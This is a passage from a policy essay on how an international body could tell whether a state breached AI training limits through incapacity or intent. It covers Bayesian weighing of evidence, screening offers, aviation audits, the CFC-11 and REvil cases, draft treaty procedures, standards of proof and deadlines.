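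Companies also have lawful reasons for secrecy. Cleanview, a firm that sells data on energy projects, notes in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* that developers often work through obscure holding companies for as long as possible. Meta used one called Wildcat LLC. A shell company is therefore weak evidence of a forbidden run. Trade secrets could also explain why a company will not show inspectors its code. Baker and colleagues suggest tests that would reveal to inspectors only whether a job complied, not the model or its data. If inspectors had a reliable test of this kind, a company could not easily refuse it on grounds of confidentiality.

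Cryptocurrency mines are a common source of steady, heavy electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of about 10,275 megawatts, the largest at 500 megawatts. A violator could present a training cluster as a mine, but the claim would be easy to test because, as Baker and colleagues point out, anyone can verify a mine's output quickly and with near certainty. A mine that has drawn 10 megawatts for a year should have produced plenty of output.

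The innocent explanation that is hardest to rule out is that a company broke its own government's rules. A dispute over the AI company xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, is a partial example, since it concerned power equipment rather than a limit on training. The Federation of American Scientists reports that in 2024 the company was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 at the site by April 2025. The Federation calls this a clear violation of the permits. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and 12 were visible that October. A foreign inspector who found the turbines first would have been wrong to conclude from them alone that the American authorities had approved all 35.

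A training run's size and expensive equipment do not prove that a government was involved. A wealthy company could build a hidden cluster, give the ministry false papers and turn away its inspectors. If the government discovered this and reported the company, it would look much less like an accomplice. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends international inspection bodies partly because national authorities might be too lenient with their own side. International inspectors could also help an honest government that lacked the power or staff to investigate a large company.

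### Combining the evidence

Inspectors will rarely find one decisive document, so they need a way to combine several weaker signs. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, shows how much each sign should change their opinion:

*new odds* = *old odds* × *P*(sign if deliberate) / *P*(sign if unnoticed)

The odds compare the chance that the government was behind the run with the chance that it failed to notice. Seeing a sign multiplies these odds by the probability of that sign if the government was behind the run, divided by its probability if the government failed to notice. A sign that is equally likely in both cases leaves the odds unchanged, however suspicious it looks.

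The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an undeclared training run took place at a private data centre that also stores military files. Guards keep inspectors out for a week, the company withholds its activity logs, and its staff refuse interviews. Of 1,000 comparable violations, 200 were deliberate and 800 went unnoticed by the government. Each obstacle appears in 50 per cent of the deliberate cases and 10 per cent of the unnoticed ones, so each is five times as common in the deliberate cases.

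A single rule protecting the military files could cause all three obstacles, so an inspector who multiplies the odds of deliberate concealment by five for each one could overstate the evidence. Suppose that when guards keep inspectors out, the company also withholds the logs in 90 per cent of deliberate cases and 75 per cent of unnoticed ones. When both happen, staff refuse interviews in the same proportions. The guards' refusal multiplies the odds by five, but the withheld logs and refused interviews each multiply them by only 1.2.

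| **Evidence so far** | **Deliberate cases, if the obstacles are independent** | **Deliberate cases, if they are linked** |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Guards refuse entry | 100 of 180 (56%) | 100 of 180 (56%) |
| Company also withholds logs | 50 of 58 (86%) | 90 of 150 (60%) |
| Staff also refuse interviews | 25 of about 26 (97%) | 81 of 126 (64%) |

The same three facts give a 97 per cent probability of guilt in one calculation and 64 per cent in the other. An inspector who overlooked the secrecy rule would be almost certain that the government was guilty, although the government would be innocent in more than a third of such cases.

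Evidence from a separate source would help more than a fourth obstacle to inspection at the same data centre. Suppose inspectors later find the finished model in a government agency's systems, and that this happens in 40 per cent of deliberate cases and 2 per cent of unnoticed ones, whatever the data centre's secrecy rules. The odds that the state hid the run would then rise twentyfold, taking the probability from 64 to 97 per cent. Before relying on this, inspectors would need to rule out that the agency acquired the model through an ordinary purchase after the run.

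The result also depends on the starting figure, and there is no history of AI violations from which to estimate it. With the same linked obstacles, a friendly government that started at 5 per cent would end at only 27 per cent, while a rival that started at 50 per cent would end at 88 per cent. Even a record of past cases would be incomplete, because investigators never see the violations that states hide successfully. A compliance body could publish its estimates for each sign and explain which signs it considers linked. Other governments could then see whether they disagreed about the evidence or had started with different levels of trust in the accused state.

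## Can a state fake incapacity or leave the rules unenforced on purpose?

A government that knows how a compliance body reasons can arrange the evidence in its own favour. If the body treats missing inspectors and poor records as signs of innocence, a state that wants to protect a forbidden training run has a reason to hire no inspectors and keep poor records. It may feign incapacity by falsely claiming that it was unable to comply, or practise deliberate laxity by choosing not to enforce the rules.

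### Ways to look helpless

The small state in the hosted run could avoid enforcing the training limit in at least four ways.

| **Behaviour** | **What the small state might do** | **Evidence that could expose it** |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about capacity | Claim that no official can obtain the cloud company's billing records | The tax office obtains them every year |
| Starving the regulator | Set up an AI office with two staff and no right to enter a data centre | Budget requests that the cabinet refused |
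| Enforcing selectively | Question every large customer except one | Files on the other customers |
| Using private firms | Let a company train a model that the state promised not to train | A contract or a promise of protection from before the run |

A lie about capacity is the easiest to disprove, because inspectors can check the facts. If the state has taken part in a practice exercise, the compliance body already knows how long the state's officials need to obtain the records.

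A government that deliberately underfunds its AI regulator does not need to lie about incapacity, because the incapacity is real. Visiting inspectors would find two overworked officials who want to do more and a law that bars them from the data centre. To learn whether the cabinet chose this, the inspectors could compare the AI office with the country's other regulators. A state that underfunds all of them is probably poor. If a state employs sixty bank supervisors but only two people to oversee a $60 million cluster of chips, the shortage looks more like a choice, although ministers may have misjudged how much the cluster mattered.

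Selective enforcement is more revealing, because each case the regulator pursues is evidence that it could pursue others. If officials questioned nine of the ten customers who rented more than 500 chips, they can hardly claim they did not know how to question the tenth. An agency with few staff still has to choose its cases and may start with the easy ones, so inspectors should compare customers of similar size.

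A government can benefit from a private firm's violation without ordering it. Under the UN's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for what a private group does on its instructions or under its direction or control. Hinting to a firm that nobody will inspect a certain data centre would probably not meet that test. The state could still have breached a duty to prevent forbidden runs, but other governments would find it harder to prove that the run was the state's own act.

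The hardest case of honest noncompliance is a government that tries to comply but is blocked at home. In a 1988 article on diplomacy and domestic politics, the political scientist Robert Putnam called this "involuntary defection". Unlike a leader who breaks a promise for advantage, the leader here cannot get it through parliament, even if the state has plenty of money and staff. Suppose the small state's government drafts a law on customer checks and parliament rejects it by three votes. Under Tallberg's test this is a capacity problem, because the government could not act alone.

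Leaders can also exploit such obstacles. Putnam observed that negotiators may understate what their parliaments will accept in order to win concessions. After signing, a government could similarly send parliament a bill it hopes will fail. A compliance body could check whether ministers campaigned for the bill and whether their own party voted for it. It could also check whether the government used the powers it already had, such as the power to refuse grid connections to new data centres.

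### The return of a banned gas

Scientists proved a violation of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone agreement, without learning what the government knew. Manufacturers once made insulating foam with CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer. The protocol required countries to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010, and they had reported almost no production since 2006. Old foam still leaks the gas, but as the stock shrinks, the amount in the atmosphere should steadily fall.

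Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the fall in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50 per cent, which pointed to a new source in the north. Starting in 2013, autumn air at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii that was rich in industrial pollutants from eastern Asia was also rich in CFC-11, a link that had not appeared in earlier years.

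Using a simple model, Montzka and colleagues estimated that annual CFC-11 emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000. Changes in the circulation of the upper atmosphere might explain as much as half of the increase. They also considered leaks from old foam and equipment, but for leaks to explain the increase, the share of the remaining stock that escaped each year would have had to double in 15 years. They concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 and not reporting it.

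*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan to find where the global rise in CFC-11 emissions came from. It estimated that eastern mainland China emitted 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase came mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces and accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The study found no significant increase in any other region where emissions could be measured, but there are too few stations to locate the rest of the rise.

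The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, went to China in 2018, immediately after the first study, and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 in the foam industry, according to its *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. The Conversation (2019) reported that the Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal factories over several years.

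CFC-11 emissions then fell quickly. Eastern China emitted about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, down from about 7,200 tonnes each year before the rise, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021). Global emissions were high until 2018 and substantially lower in 2019, the year after Montzka and colleagues published their findings.

The fall makes lasting incapacity an unlikely explanation. Some producers may have stopped because of the publicity rather than Chinese enforcement, but a state with no control over its factories would probably not have seen such a rapid change. Intent is much harder to infer from the measurements, because China would have reported the same wrong figures whether its government was hiding the factories or did not know about them.

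A foreign campaign group found the illegal use soon after it started looking, so Chinese inspectors could probably have found it too. But the inspectors had little reason to search for a chemical that everyone thought was gone. The authorities closed some factories, so some officials knew of some illegal production and acted on it. Local officials may have protected factories that provided jobs, without telling Beijing.

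The fall in emissions also does not show whether the government knew about the problem before 2018. A government that learned of it that year would have cracked down, and so would one that had tolerated it until foreigners noticed. Records from before 2018 would be better evidence, especially any warnings that reached the national ministry and any inspections it cancelled.

An AI compliance body would usually have less evidence. CFC-11 drifts across borders, so other countries can sample it without China's permission, but a training run releases nothing comparable. The scientists also took about five years to notice the new emissions and publish their findings, while the hosted run lasts thirty days.

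### Arrests at a convenient moment

A government may suddenly enforce a rule after appearing unable to do so. On 14 January 2022, Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) arrested 14 people whom it accused of belonging to REvil, a ransomware group that locked victims' computer files and demanded payment to release them. REvil had extorted hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Krebs on Security (2022). Officers searched more than two dozen addresses in several parts of Russia. They seized luxury cars and millions of dollars in cash, and the FSB said it had identified every member of the group, according to TASS's *Russia detains REvil ransomware hackers after notification from US*.

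The raids show that the FSB, Russia's security service, had enough detectives for such an operation, but it may have lacked information earlier. The FSB said it acted after a notification from the United States, so the raids do not prove that Russia could have found the hackers by itself a year earlier. To judge the earlier inaction, an outsider would need to know when the FSB first had the names and what it did with them before January.

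The timing suggests that politics played a part. Russia had stationed 100,000 troops near Ukraine, and Krebs on Security reports that many experts saw the arrests as an attempt to reduce tension. If they were right, Russia had been able to enforce its laws against the group and did so when it wanted something in return.

Russian courts convicted at least eight of the suspects, even though Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks after the arrests and observers doubted that the suspects would ever face trial. Four received sentences of between four and a half and six years, according to SecurityWeek. Another four received five years, but the court released them for time already served (CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members*). The arrests were therefore more than a show for the Americans, even if they were timed for diplomatic reasons.

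Late enforcement could expose a false claim of incapacity in an AI case too. Suppose the small state says in March that it cannot close the customer's account. In June, the day before a vote on suspending the country's chip imports, officials close it with a single phone call. If they already had everything they needed to close it in March, the claim was probably false.

### A dispute over the rule itself

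In 2026 the United States accused China of tolerating distillation by AI companies, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. China does not accept that this is wrong. On 8 September, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, that they said were distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies described fraudulent accounts and intermediaries that hid where the requests came from, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

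The agencies were more cautious about the government's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* describes Beijing as tacitly encouraging the alleged practice but not directing it.

China rejects the accusations. In July its commerce ministry said they lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026)). In September it called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and accused the United States of trying to protect a monopoly (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)).

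Reuters journalists examined more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, government documents and other records. They found that distillation of American models had spread from universities into industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Alibaba researchers, for example, used two OpenAI models to produce training material for their own smaller models. Official documents encouraged distillation as a cheap way to bring AI into factories, but did not instruct companies to distil American models.

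American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. This account comes from an American official and gives only one side's version of the meeting.

Experts outside China also disagree with calling distillation theft. In an open letter, Microsoft (2026) and other American companies urged policymakers not to confuse a widely used technique with misappropriation. Lee (2026) argues in *The Law of Knowledge Distillation* that the legality of distillation depends on how a company gained access to the other model and which contracts or laws limited that access.

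Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, considers a trade-secret claim very unlikely to succeed under current American law, because the companies receive only the kind of answers that any customer could get. False identities are a bigger legal risk, because opening new accounts under false names could break American computer-crime law if the provider has already cut the company off. The American developer Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

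A compliance body could not call any of this a deliberate violation by China, because China has not promised to prevent distillation. The disagreement is more like Croatia's dispute over its Kyoto allowance, which also concerned what the rule required. Even if a treaty banned distillation, the American allegation would not be enough to show a deliberate violation, because a government can know about a practice without ordering or protecting it.

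Negotiators could write a narrower rule that requires each state to stop its companies from using false identities to reach foreign AI models, without restricting ordinary distillation. Once another government had named six companies and described their methods, China could no longer claim ignorance of the allegation, although it could still dispute the evidence. If China investigated and cleared the companies, outsiders would need to see the account records to tell whether the investigation was honest or a cover-up. If it refused to investigate at all, a lack of capacity would be a poor excuse.

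### An offer that a violator would refuse

A compliance body can also create evidence by making an offer that honest and dishonest states would answer differently, which economists call screening. It could offer the help of foreign experts who would work in the ministry, read the cloud company's records and enter the data centre. An honest but weak government would gain the staff it needs, while one protecting a forbidden run would be letting in the people most likely to discover it.

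Let *B* be what the help is worth to a government, *C* what the access costs it, and *R* the cost of refusing, such as a suspension of chip imports. A government accepts if *C* − *B*, the net cost of accepting, is less than *R*. The offer separates the two kinds of state if both of these conditions hold:

*C*(honest) − *B*(honest) < *R*

*C*(violator) − *B*(violator) > *R*

The cost of refusing therefore has to be greater than the honest state's net cost and less than the violator's.

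As an invented example, suppose the help is worth $3 million a year to either government. The experts' presence costs an honest state $1 million in disruption, so it gains $2 million by accepting and needs no threat. The violator suffers the same disruption but also has a 60 per cent chance of being caught, which would cost it $20 million. Its expected cost is $1 million + 0.6 × $20 million = $13 million, so accepting leaves it $10 million worse off even with the help. If refusal costs nothing, the honest state accepts and the violator refuses.

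The test can fail because honest states may also fear inspectors. The data centre might hold military files, or the government might suspect that some inspectors work for a rival's intelligence service. Suppose access would cost one honest state $8 million and another, with more sensitive secrets, $15 million.

| **State** | **Net cost of accepting** | **If refusal costs nothing** | **If refusal costs $7 million** | **If refusal costs $11 million** |
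|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, few secrets | −$2 million | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Honest, some secrets | $5 million | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| Honest, sensitive secrets | $12 million | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Violator | $10 million | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |

If refusing a visit costs nothing, two honest states refuse along with the violator, so a refusal is weak evidence of guilt. If it costs $7 million, the honest state with some secrets accepts and the violator still refuses. At $11 million, the violator accepts too, but the honest state with the most sensitive secrets still refuses. No single cost would make that honest state accept and the violator refuse, because the honest state has more to lose from the visit.

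A compliance body would not know these figures and could easily set the cost of refusal too high or too low. If the cost were $11 million, accepting experts would no longer be a sign of innocence, because a violator would accept them too. That cost might still be useful, because the experts would have a 60 per cent chance of finding the run once they were in the violator's data centre.

Changing the terms of access may work better than raising the cost of refusal. The state could reject experts from rival countries, and the experts could read billing records without opening military files. Suppose these limits cut the cost to an honest state with sensitive secrets from $15 million to $4 million, and the chance of catching a violator from 60 to 40 per cent. The honest state's net cost would fall to $1 million and the violator's to $6 million. If refusal cost anything between those figures,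 the honest state would do better to accept access and the violator to refuse it.

Too many limits would ruin the test. If the violator could cut its chance of being caught to 5 per cent by moving the chips before the experts arrived, its expected cost would be only $2 million. It would then accept help worth $3 million and could point to the visit as proof of its good faith. Money without access would be even easier to accept, and would also give states a reason to keep failing.

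Screening might catch deliberate laxity as well as a hidden run. A government that hires no inspectors because it wants to keep a profitable customer would lose that income if foreign experts did the work, so it might refuse their help. But an honest government might also refuse because its parliament will not allow foreign officials into the country, which is Putnam's problem again. The compliance body could then offer to train local staff instead, if it could test their work with unannounced exercises.

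The test would reveal little about the major power in the secret run. It has its own engineers, so it doesn't need the help. Even an innocent major power would probably keep foreign experts out of a state-controlled site with military secrets.

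## Who should make the diagnosis, by what procedure and how fast?

Since 1999, civil aviation auditors have measured how well governments can enforce safety rules, without waiting for something to go wrong. One of the main proposals for governing AI copies this approach.

### How aviation audits governments

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits governments rather than airlines. Its auditors check whether each state has aviation laws, detailed rules, a functioning authority, qualified staff, technical guidance, a licensing system, regular inspections and a way to get safety problems fixed. Between 2022 and 2024 they worked from 790 standard questions, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. They turn the answers into a score for "effective implementation":

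*score* = *satisfactory answers* / *applicable questions* × 100

Questions about aircraft manufacturing do not apply to a country that makes no aircraft, so it loses no points for lacking that industry. The world average score was 68.67 per cent at the end of 2024, but scores for particular tasks are more informative.

| **Average score, 2024 (per cent)** | **Aviation law** | **Regular inspections** | **Getting problems fixed** |
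|---|---|---|---|
| **World** | 78.3 | 63.1 | 57.1 |
| **Europe and North Atlantic** | 84.5 | 76.8 | 70.5 |
| **Western and Central Africa** | 82.6 | 48.5 | 35.7 |

Western and Central African states have laws almost as complete as Europe's, but score about half as well at getting problems fixed. Auditors of AI oversight who looked only at laws would miss a gap like this.

The score does not show why a state falls short. ICAO's *Indicator Catalogue 1.001* defines it as both a measure of capability and an indication of compliance, so a government that has inspectors but does not use them could lose the same points as one that has none. Auditors also record a deficiency whenever they cannot obtain enough evidence that a state meets a requirement, so a low score may partly reflect missing paperwork. ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA* also notes that a review group found some audit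 questions unrelated to safety oversight.

Scores can go out of date too. When ICAO compared successive audits over ten years, it found 50 cases in which a state's score had risen, by an average of 21 points, and 39 in which it had fallen, by an average of 15. An old audit would be an even worse guide in AI, where one new data centre can greatly change what a government has to supervise.

According to ICAO, the programme had reached 187 of its 193 member states by January 2025, and those 187 oversee 99 per cent of international air traffic. The other six were Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen. Some of the states that could most credibly claim incapacity therefore have no score to support the claim.

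For urgent problems, auditors can issue a "significant safety concern". According to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, this means that the state is not supervising aviation well enough, not necessarily that any airline or aircraft is unsafe. ICAO reports that nine such concerns, affecting six states, remained open at the end of 2024. The warning is not an accusation against the government, but other countries can act on it. The US aviation regulator, for example, can ban airlines based in a country whose oversight falls below ICAO's standards.

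### What AI proposals include

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries in a similar way. It would check whether a country had adopted the agreed rules and whether it could reliably enforce them. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

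One possible standard would require a licence for any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips and require the operator to report customers training the most advanced models. Under it, the small state would have had to license its data centre before the hosted run, and the cloud company would have had to watch for such customers.

Small states could also ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, which would make a later diagnosis easier. If the monitors told the government about the hosted run and it still did not act, the cause could not be a lack of inspectors. The organisation would share the blame if its monitors missed the run.

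Certification itself would not distinguish incapacity from intent, because a government that cannot enforce the rules and one that chooses not to would both fail. The proposal also covers only civilian AI and excludes systems that a state builds for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence, so the secret run might fall outside it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also covers state projects. It is a later version of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* and differs from it mainly in who makes the decisions.

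| | **Draft treaty** | **Later draft agreement** |
|---|---|---|
| **Council** | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, which may admit others |
| **Decisions on inspections and violations** | Majority vote | Consensus |
| **Time to acknowledge a complaint** | 36 hours | 36 hours |
| **Time to explain** | 5 days | 5 days |
| **Time to admit inspectors** | 24 hours | 24 hours |

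Neither version has a test for incapacity or intent. Under both, the council must assume that unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. This assumption covers the developer's aim but not what the host government knew. If the council finds a violation, it can choose, regardless of the cause, to order extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend emergency action.

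Both drafts require a government that discovers a forbidden run to report and halt it, and this rule would still help with a diagnosis. If the small state reported and halted the run, it would have good evidence that it was willing to comply. If it knew about the run and stayed silent, it would have broken a further rule, however few inspectors it had.

### Who may raise a case, and who gathers the facts?

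Both drafts let any party complain about any other. If only governments could start a case, powerful violators would often escape, because other states might fear retaliation. The compliance body's staff should therefore be able to open cases too, using inspection data or whistleblower reports.

Too many complaints could overwhelm a weak state, since a ministry with two AI officials might spend the whole year answering them. The drafts limit surprise inspections to 20 a year in each country, but that still allows about one every 18 days. Staff could combine complaints about the same site and dismiss those without credible evidence before the ministry had to reply.

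Baker and colleagues suggest that reporting duties could help establish who was to blame, since a cloud company or host government should usually notice a violation sooner than an international inspector. But a government's failure to report a violation is evidence of intent only if the government could have noticed it.

A government that investigates itself can easily excuse its own violation. Trager and colleagues would still have home governments supervise the most advanced companies, because international inspectors might leak technical secrets. Small states would be more likely to rely on international monitors. Outsiders could therefore end up watching the weakest states closely while major powers report on themselves.

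International investigators could reduce this imbalance by requesting the same basic records in every case, including chip inventories, customer bills, orders to the data centre and refused budget requests. The team would need engineers and someone who understands public administration. Without the latter, it might establish what the chips did but not why nobody intervened.

Under the drafts, both the accused state and the state that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. This gives honest states some protection against spies, but a violator could use it to reject the most capable experts. The drafts also propose agreeing on lists of inspectors in advance, which would make such rejections harder during a dispute.

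### What may the accused state see and answer?

An early warning lets an honest government correct a mistake, but it also gives a violator time to remove evidence. The drafts partly address this by letting officials from other countries watch the site and search departing vehicles in the 24 hours before inspectors enter. A government with credible evidence can also request an inspection without waiting five days for an explanation.

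A five-day deadline for a full explanation may be too short for a weak state. In the imagined practice exercise, the cloud company took eleven days to hand over its billing records, so an honest ministry would have missed the deadline. The ministry could still have acknowledged the complaint and shown that it had requested the records. If the compliance body accepted this as an interim reply, it would avoid mistaking slow paperwork for a refusal.

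The drafts require the council to provide "appropriate information" about a complaint, but do not specify how much the accused state may see. The later version also requires its technical staff to give the United States and China all the information the staff receive, unfiltered. If either country carried out the secret run, it would see the evidence against itself as inspectors collected it. The draft protects whistleblowers' identities, but a government with the rest of the file might still work out who they were.

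A small state has the opposite problem if its accuser relies on intercepted messages and refuses to show them. Refusing all secret evidence would excuse some violators, because only spies may know about a hidden site. But a weak state couldn't challenge a false or misunderstood report if secret evidence were accepted unchecked.

After its inspectors learned about Iraq's hidden nuclear sites, the IAEA decided to consider intelligence from governments, but kept its own ability to check it. According to Trager and colleagues, the agency let only a few staff see the intelligence, made them sign secrecy agreements and punished leaks. Governments could also brief the director general privately.

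These precautions mainly protect the government that supplies the intelligence. To protect the accused as well, a compliance body could appoint an independent lawyer with security clearance to examine the material and challenge it on the accused state's behalf. It could also require some evidence from another source before finding that a violation was deliberate. That requirement would let some guilty states escape, but it would prevent any state from losing its case solely because of a document its rival controlled.

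### How much proof is enough?

Existing institutions use different standards of proof. The International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence before it would hold Serbia responsible for genocide, while the investigators of Syria's chemical attacks needed only reasonable grounds. The later draft agreement requires "credible information" for a surprise inspection but states no standard for finding a violation.

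A high standard excuses more violators and a low one punishes more innocent states, so the right level depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the violation was deliberate, *W* the harm of wrongly punishing a state, and *E* the harm of wrongly excusing one. Punishment does less expected harm than excusing the state if

*p* × *E* > (1 − *p*) × *W*

which is the same as

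*p* > *W* / (*W* + *E*)

If wrongly punishing a weak state is as harmful as excusing a guilty one, punishment is justified when the probability of a deliberate violation is above 50 per cent. If it is three times as harmful, the threshold rises to 75 per cent. In the earlier example of guards, missing logs and refused interviews, the probability was 64 per cent, which is above the first threshold but below the second. Finding the model in a government agency's systems raised the probability to 97 per cent, which is above both.

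A compliance body would have to estimate these harms, and its members would disagree about them. But the formula shows why the standard of proof should depend on the response. A short pause does an innocent state much less harm than long-term sanctions, so it needs less proof. Baker and colleagues list several responses to ambiguous evidence, from least to most severe: a request for clarification, focused investigations, more intrusive checks, temporary pauses and partial penalties.

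The compliance body can fairly ask a state that claims incapacity for the budgets and staff lists that could support its claim, since the state holds them. If those records are too poor to prove incapacity, that does not prove intent, and the compliance body should still have to prove that the violation was deliberate.

### Who should vote?

The consensus rule in the later draft would let the United States, China or any country that joined the council block an inspection of its own territory. A small state outside the council would have no vote, so it could not stop the two major powers from agreeing to find it in violation.

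Majority voting, as in the earlier draft, would prevent one country from blocking action against itself. If all 15 members voted, eight could approve an inspection or find a violation. But an unpopular small state might lose a vote because it had few allies on the council, and major powers might refuse to join an agreement that let others outvote them. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving some board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. They also warn that referring violations to the UN Security Council is highly politicised, and recommend a faster response for AI.

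Much of this difficulty arises because the same vote settles both the diagnosis and the penalty. In aviation, ICAO's auditors judge a country's oversight, and national regulators then decide whether its airlines may land. An AI agreement could have independent experts publish their findings on the facts and the cause, while a council of governments decides only the response. A veto could then block a penalty but not the diagnosis. Governments would still try to influence the choice of experts, so the agreement would need to give experts fixed terms and bar them from judging their own country's case.

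### What if the experts cannot decide?

If a compliance body treated every undecided case as incapacity, a violator could benefit from destroying its records, but treating them all as deliberate would punish states that never had good records.

Leaving the decision to individual governments would not solve the problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which states use security features on AI chips to prove they are following the rules. If a state broke the rules or stopped providing proof, others would retaliate, probably by ceasing to comply. The threat of retaliation could deter a rival major power, but an honest breakdown in a small state's monitoring might look like defiance and provoke the same retaliation.

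A better default would be a formal finding of "cause not established" that imposes duties that make sense whatever the cause. The state would have to stop the run, preserve the records and admit inspectors, and the experts would return to the question on a fixed date. The finding should carry no presumption of innocence or guilt. It should not expire just because council members disagree, since a violator's allies could then end the case by waiting.

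### One track or separate tracks?

A compliance body could start every case with questions and offers of help, and move to penalties if the state failed to cooperate. The FATF and the European Commission both use versions of this approach. Its main advantage is that the body doesn't have to guess the cause of a breach at the beginning. The state's response to each request gives the body better evidence for its next decision. The body can also help the state and put pressure on it at the same time. The risk is that a violator will cooperate just enough to delay the harsher steps until it has finished training its model.

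The alternative is to choose between help and penalties at the start, as the Kyoto Protocol did, based on which rule a state had broken. The best argument for this is that advisers need honest information, and a ministry may not tell them how weak its inspections are if they could also recommend sanctions. Separate tracks also let a body respond firmly to a state laboratory's violation without first spending weeks offering technical assistance. But if the body puts a case on the wrong track, a state that lacks capacity may face penalties without help, or a deliberate violator may receive months of advice.

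A single track seems better for most AI cases, because the cause will often be unclear at first and may change once the government learns of the run. It would need two exceptions. A case involving a state laboratory should begin at a more serious step, and advisers should not pass on what a government tells them in confidence, except evidence that a forbidden run is planned or under way. Investigators could still demand the underlying records.

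### How fast should the procedure be?

The main training run for Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 model took 510 hours, or about 21 days, on 8,192 Nvidia B200 chips, according to Lockwood. Epoch AI found that training times for the most advanced language models had grown by about 40 per cent a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer could get a better result by starting later with better chips and methods. On that trend, the longest runs would reach this limit around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029.

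| **Procedure or training run** | **Time** |
|---|---|
| Admitting inspectors under the drafts | 24 hours |
| Explaining a suspected violation under the drafts | 5 days |
| Microsoft's run | 21 days |
| Hosted run | 30 days |
| Syria's cure period | 90 days |
| Longest run that makes economic sense | About 9 months |
| FATF process before it might blacklist a slow reformer | About 2 years |

A cure period as long as Syria's would be long enough for the customer to repeat the hosted run three times. In two years, the customer could complete 24 such runs, or two of the longest runs that make economic sense.

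A run can break a limit long before it ends, so even these comparisons may make a compliance body seem faster than it is. At the speed of the hosted run, 2,000 H100s would take about 15 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and 10,000 would take three days. A major power with 100,000 could pass the limit in about seven hours, before it had to acknowledge a complaint. Detection would take further time. Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals pay less attention to finding chips outside the control system than to supervising those inside it.

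No procedure could reliably diagnose the cause in seven hours, so the order to stop a run cannot wait for the diagnosis. The experts may need weeks to examine budgets and messages and to question witnesses. Rushing them would mostly harm states with poor records, while a major power would have lawyers ready to reply.

Deadlines should instead depend on how difficult each task is. The small state could reasonably have two days to order the customer's account closed, two weeks to hand over billing records, 90 days to propose new rules and two years to build an inspectorate. Missing the two-day deadline would be much stronger evidence of unwillingness than missing the two-year one, because closing an account takes little money or expertise.

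## When does help build compliance, and when does it reward failure?

A small state that has two years to build an inspectorate will probably need money and people from abroad. Rich countries have paid for this kind of help under the Montreal Protocol, the ozone agreement, since 1991. Russia was the hardest case, because nobody could be sure how much of its problem was poverty and how much was bargaining.

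### Paying the extra cost

The Multilateral Fund helps developing countries meet their obligations under the protocol. Governments refill it every three years, after experts estimate what those countries need, and its budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million. According to its *Pioneering environmental change*, the Fund had paid out $3.9 billion by the end of 2025 and approved almost $600 million more. By June 2026 it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, averaging about $420,000 each. The projects include new laws, government offices that deal with the protocol, and training for customs officers, all of which an AI agreement would need too.

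The fund pays only the "incremental cost", meaning the extra expense of complying. The World Bank's *Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phase-Out Project* (1999) used the same idea for a Siberian company that serviced 58,000 pieces of refrigeration equipment. Capturing and reusing the old gas would cost the company $1.75 million after subtracting taxes and savings, and the proposed grant covered $1.70 million of that.

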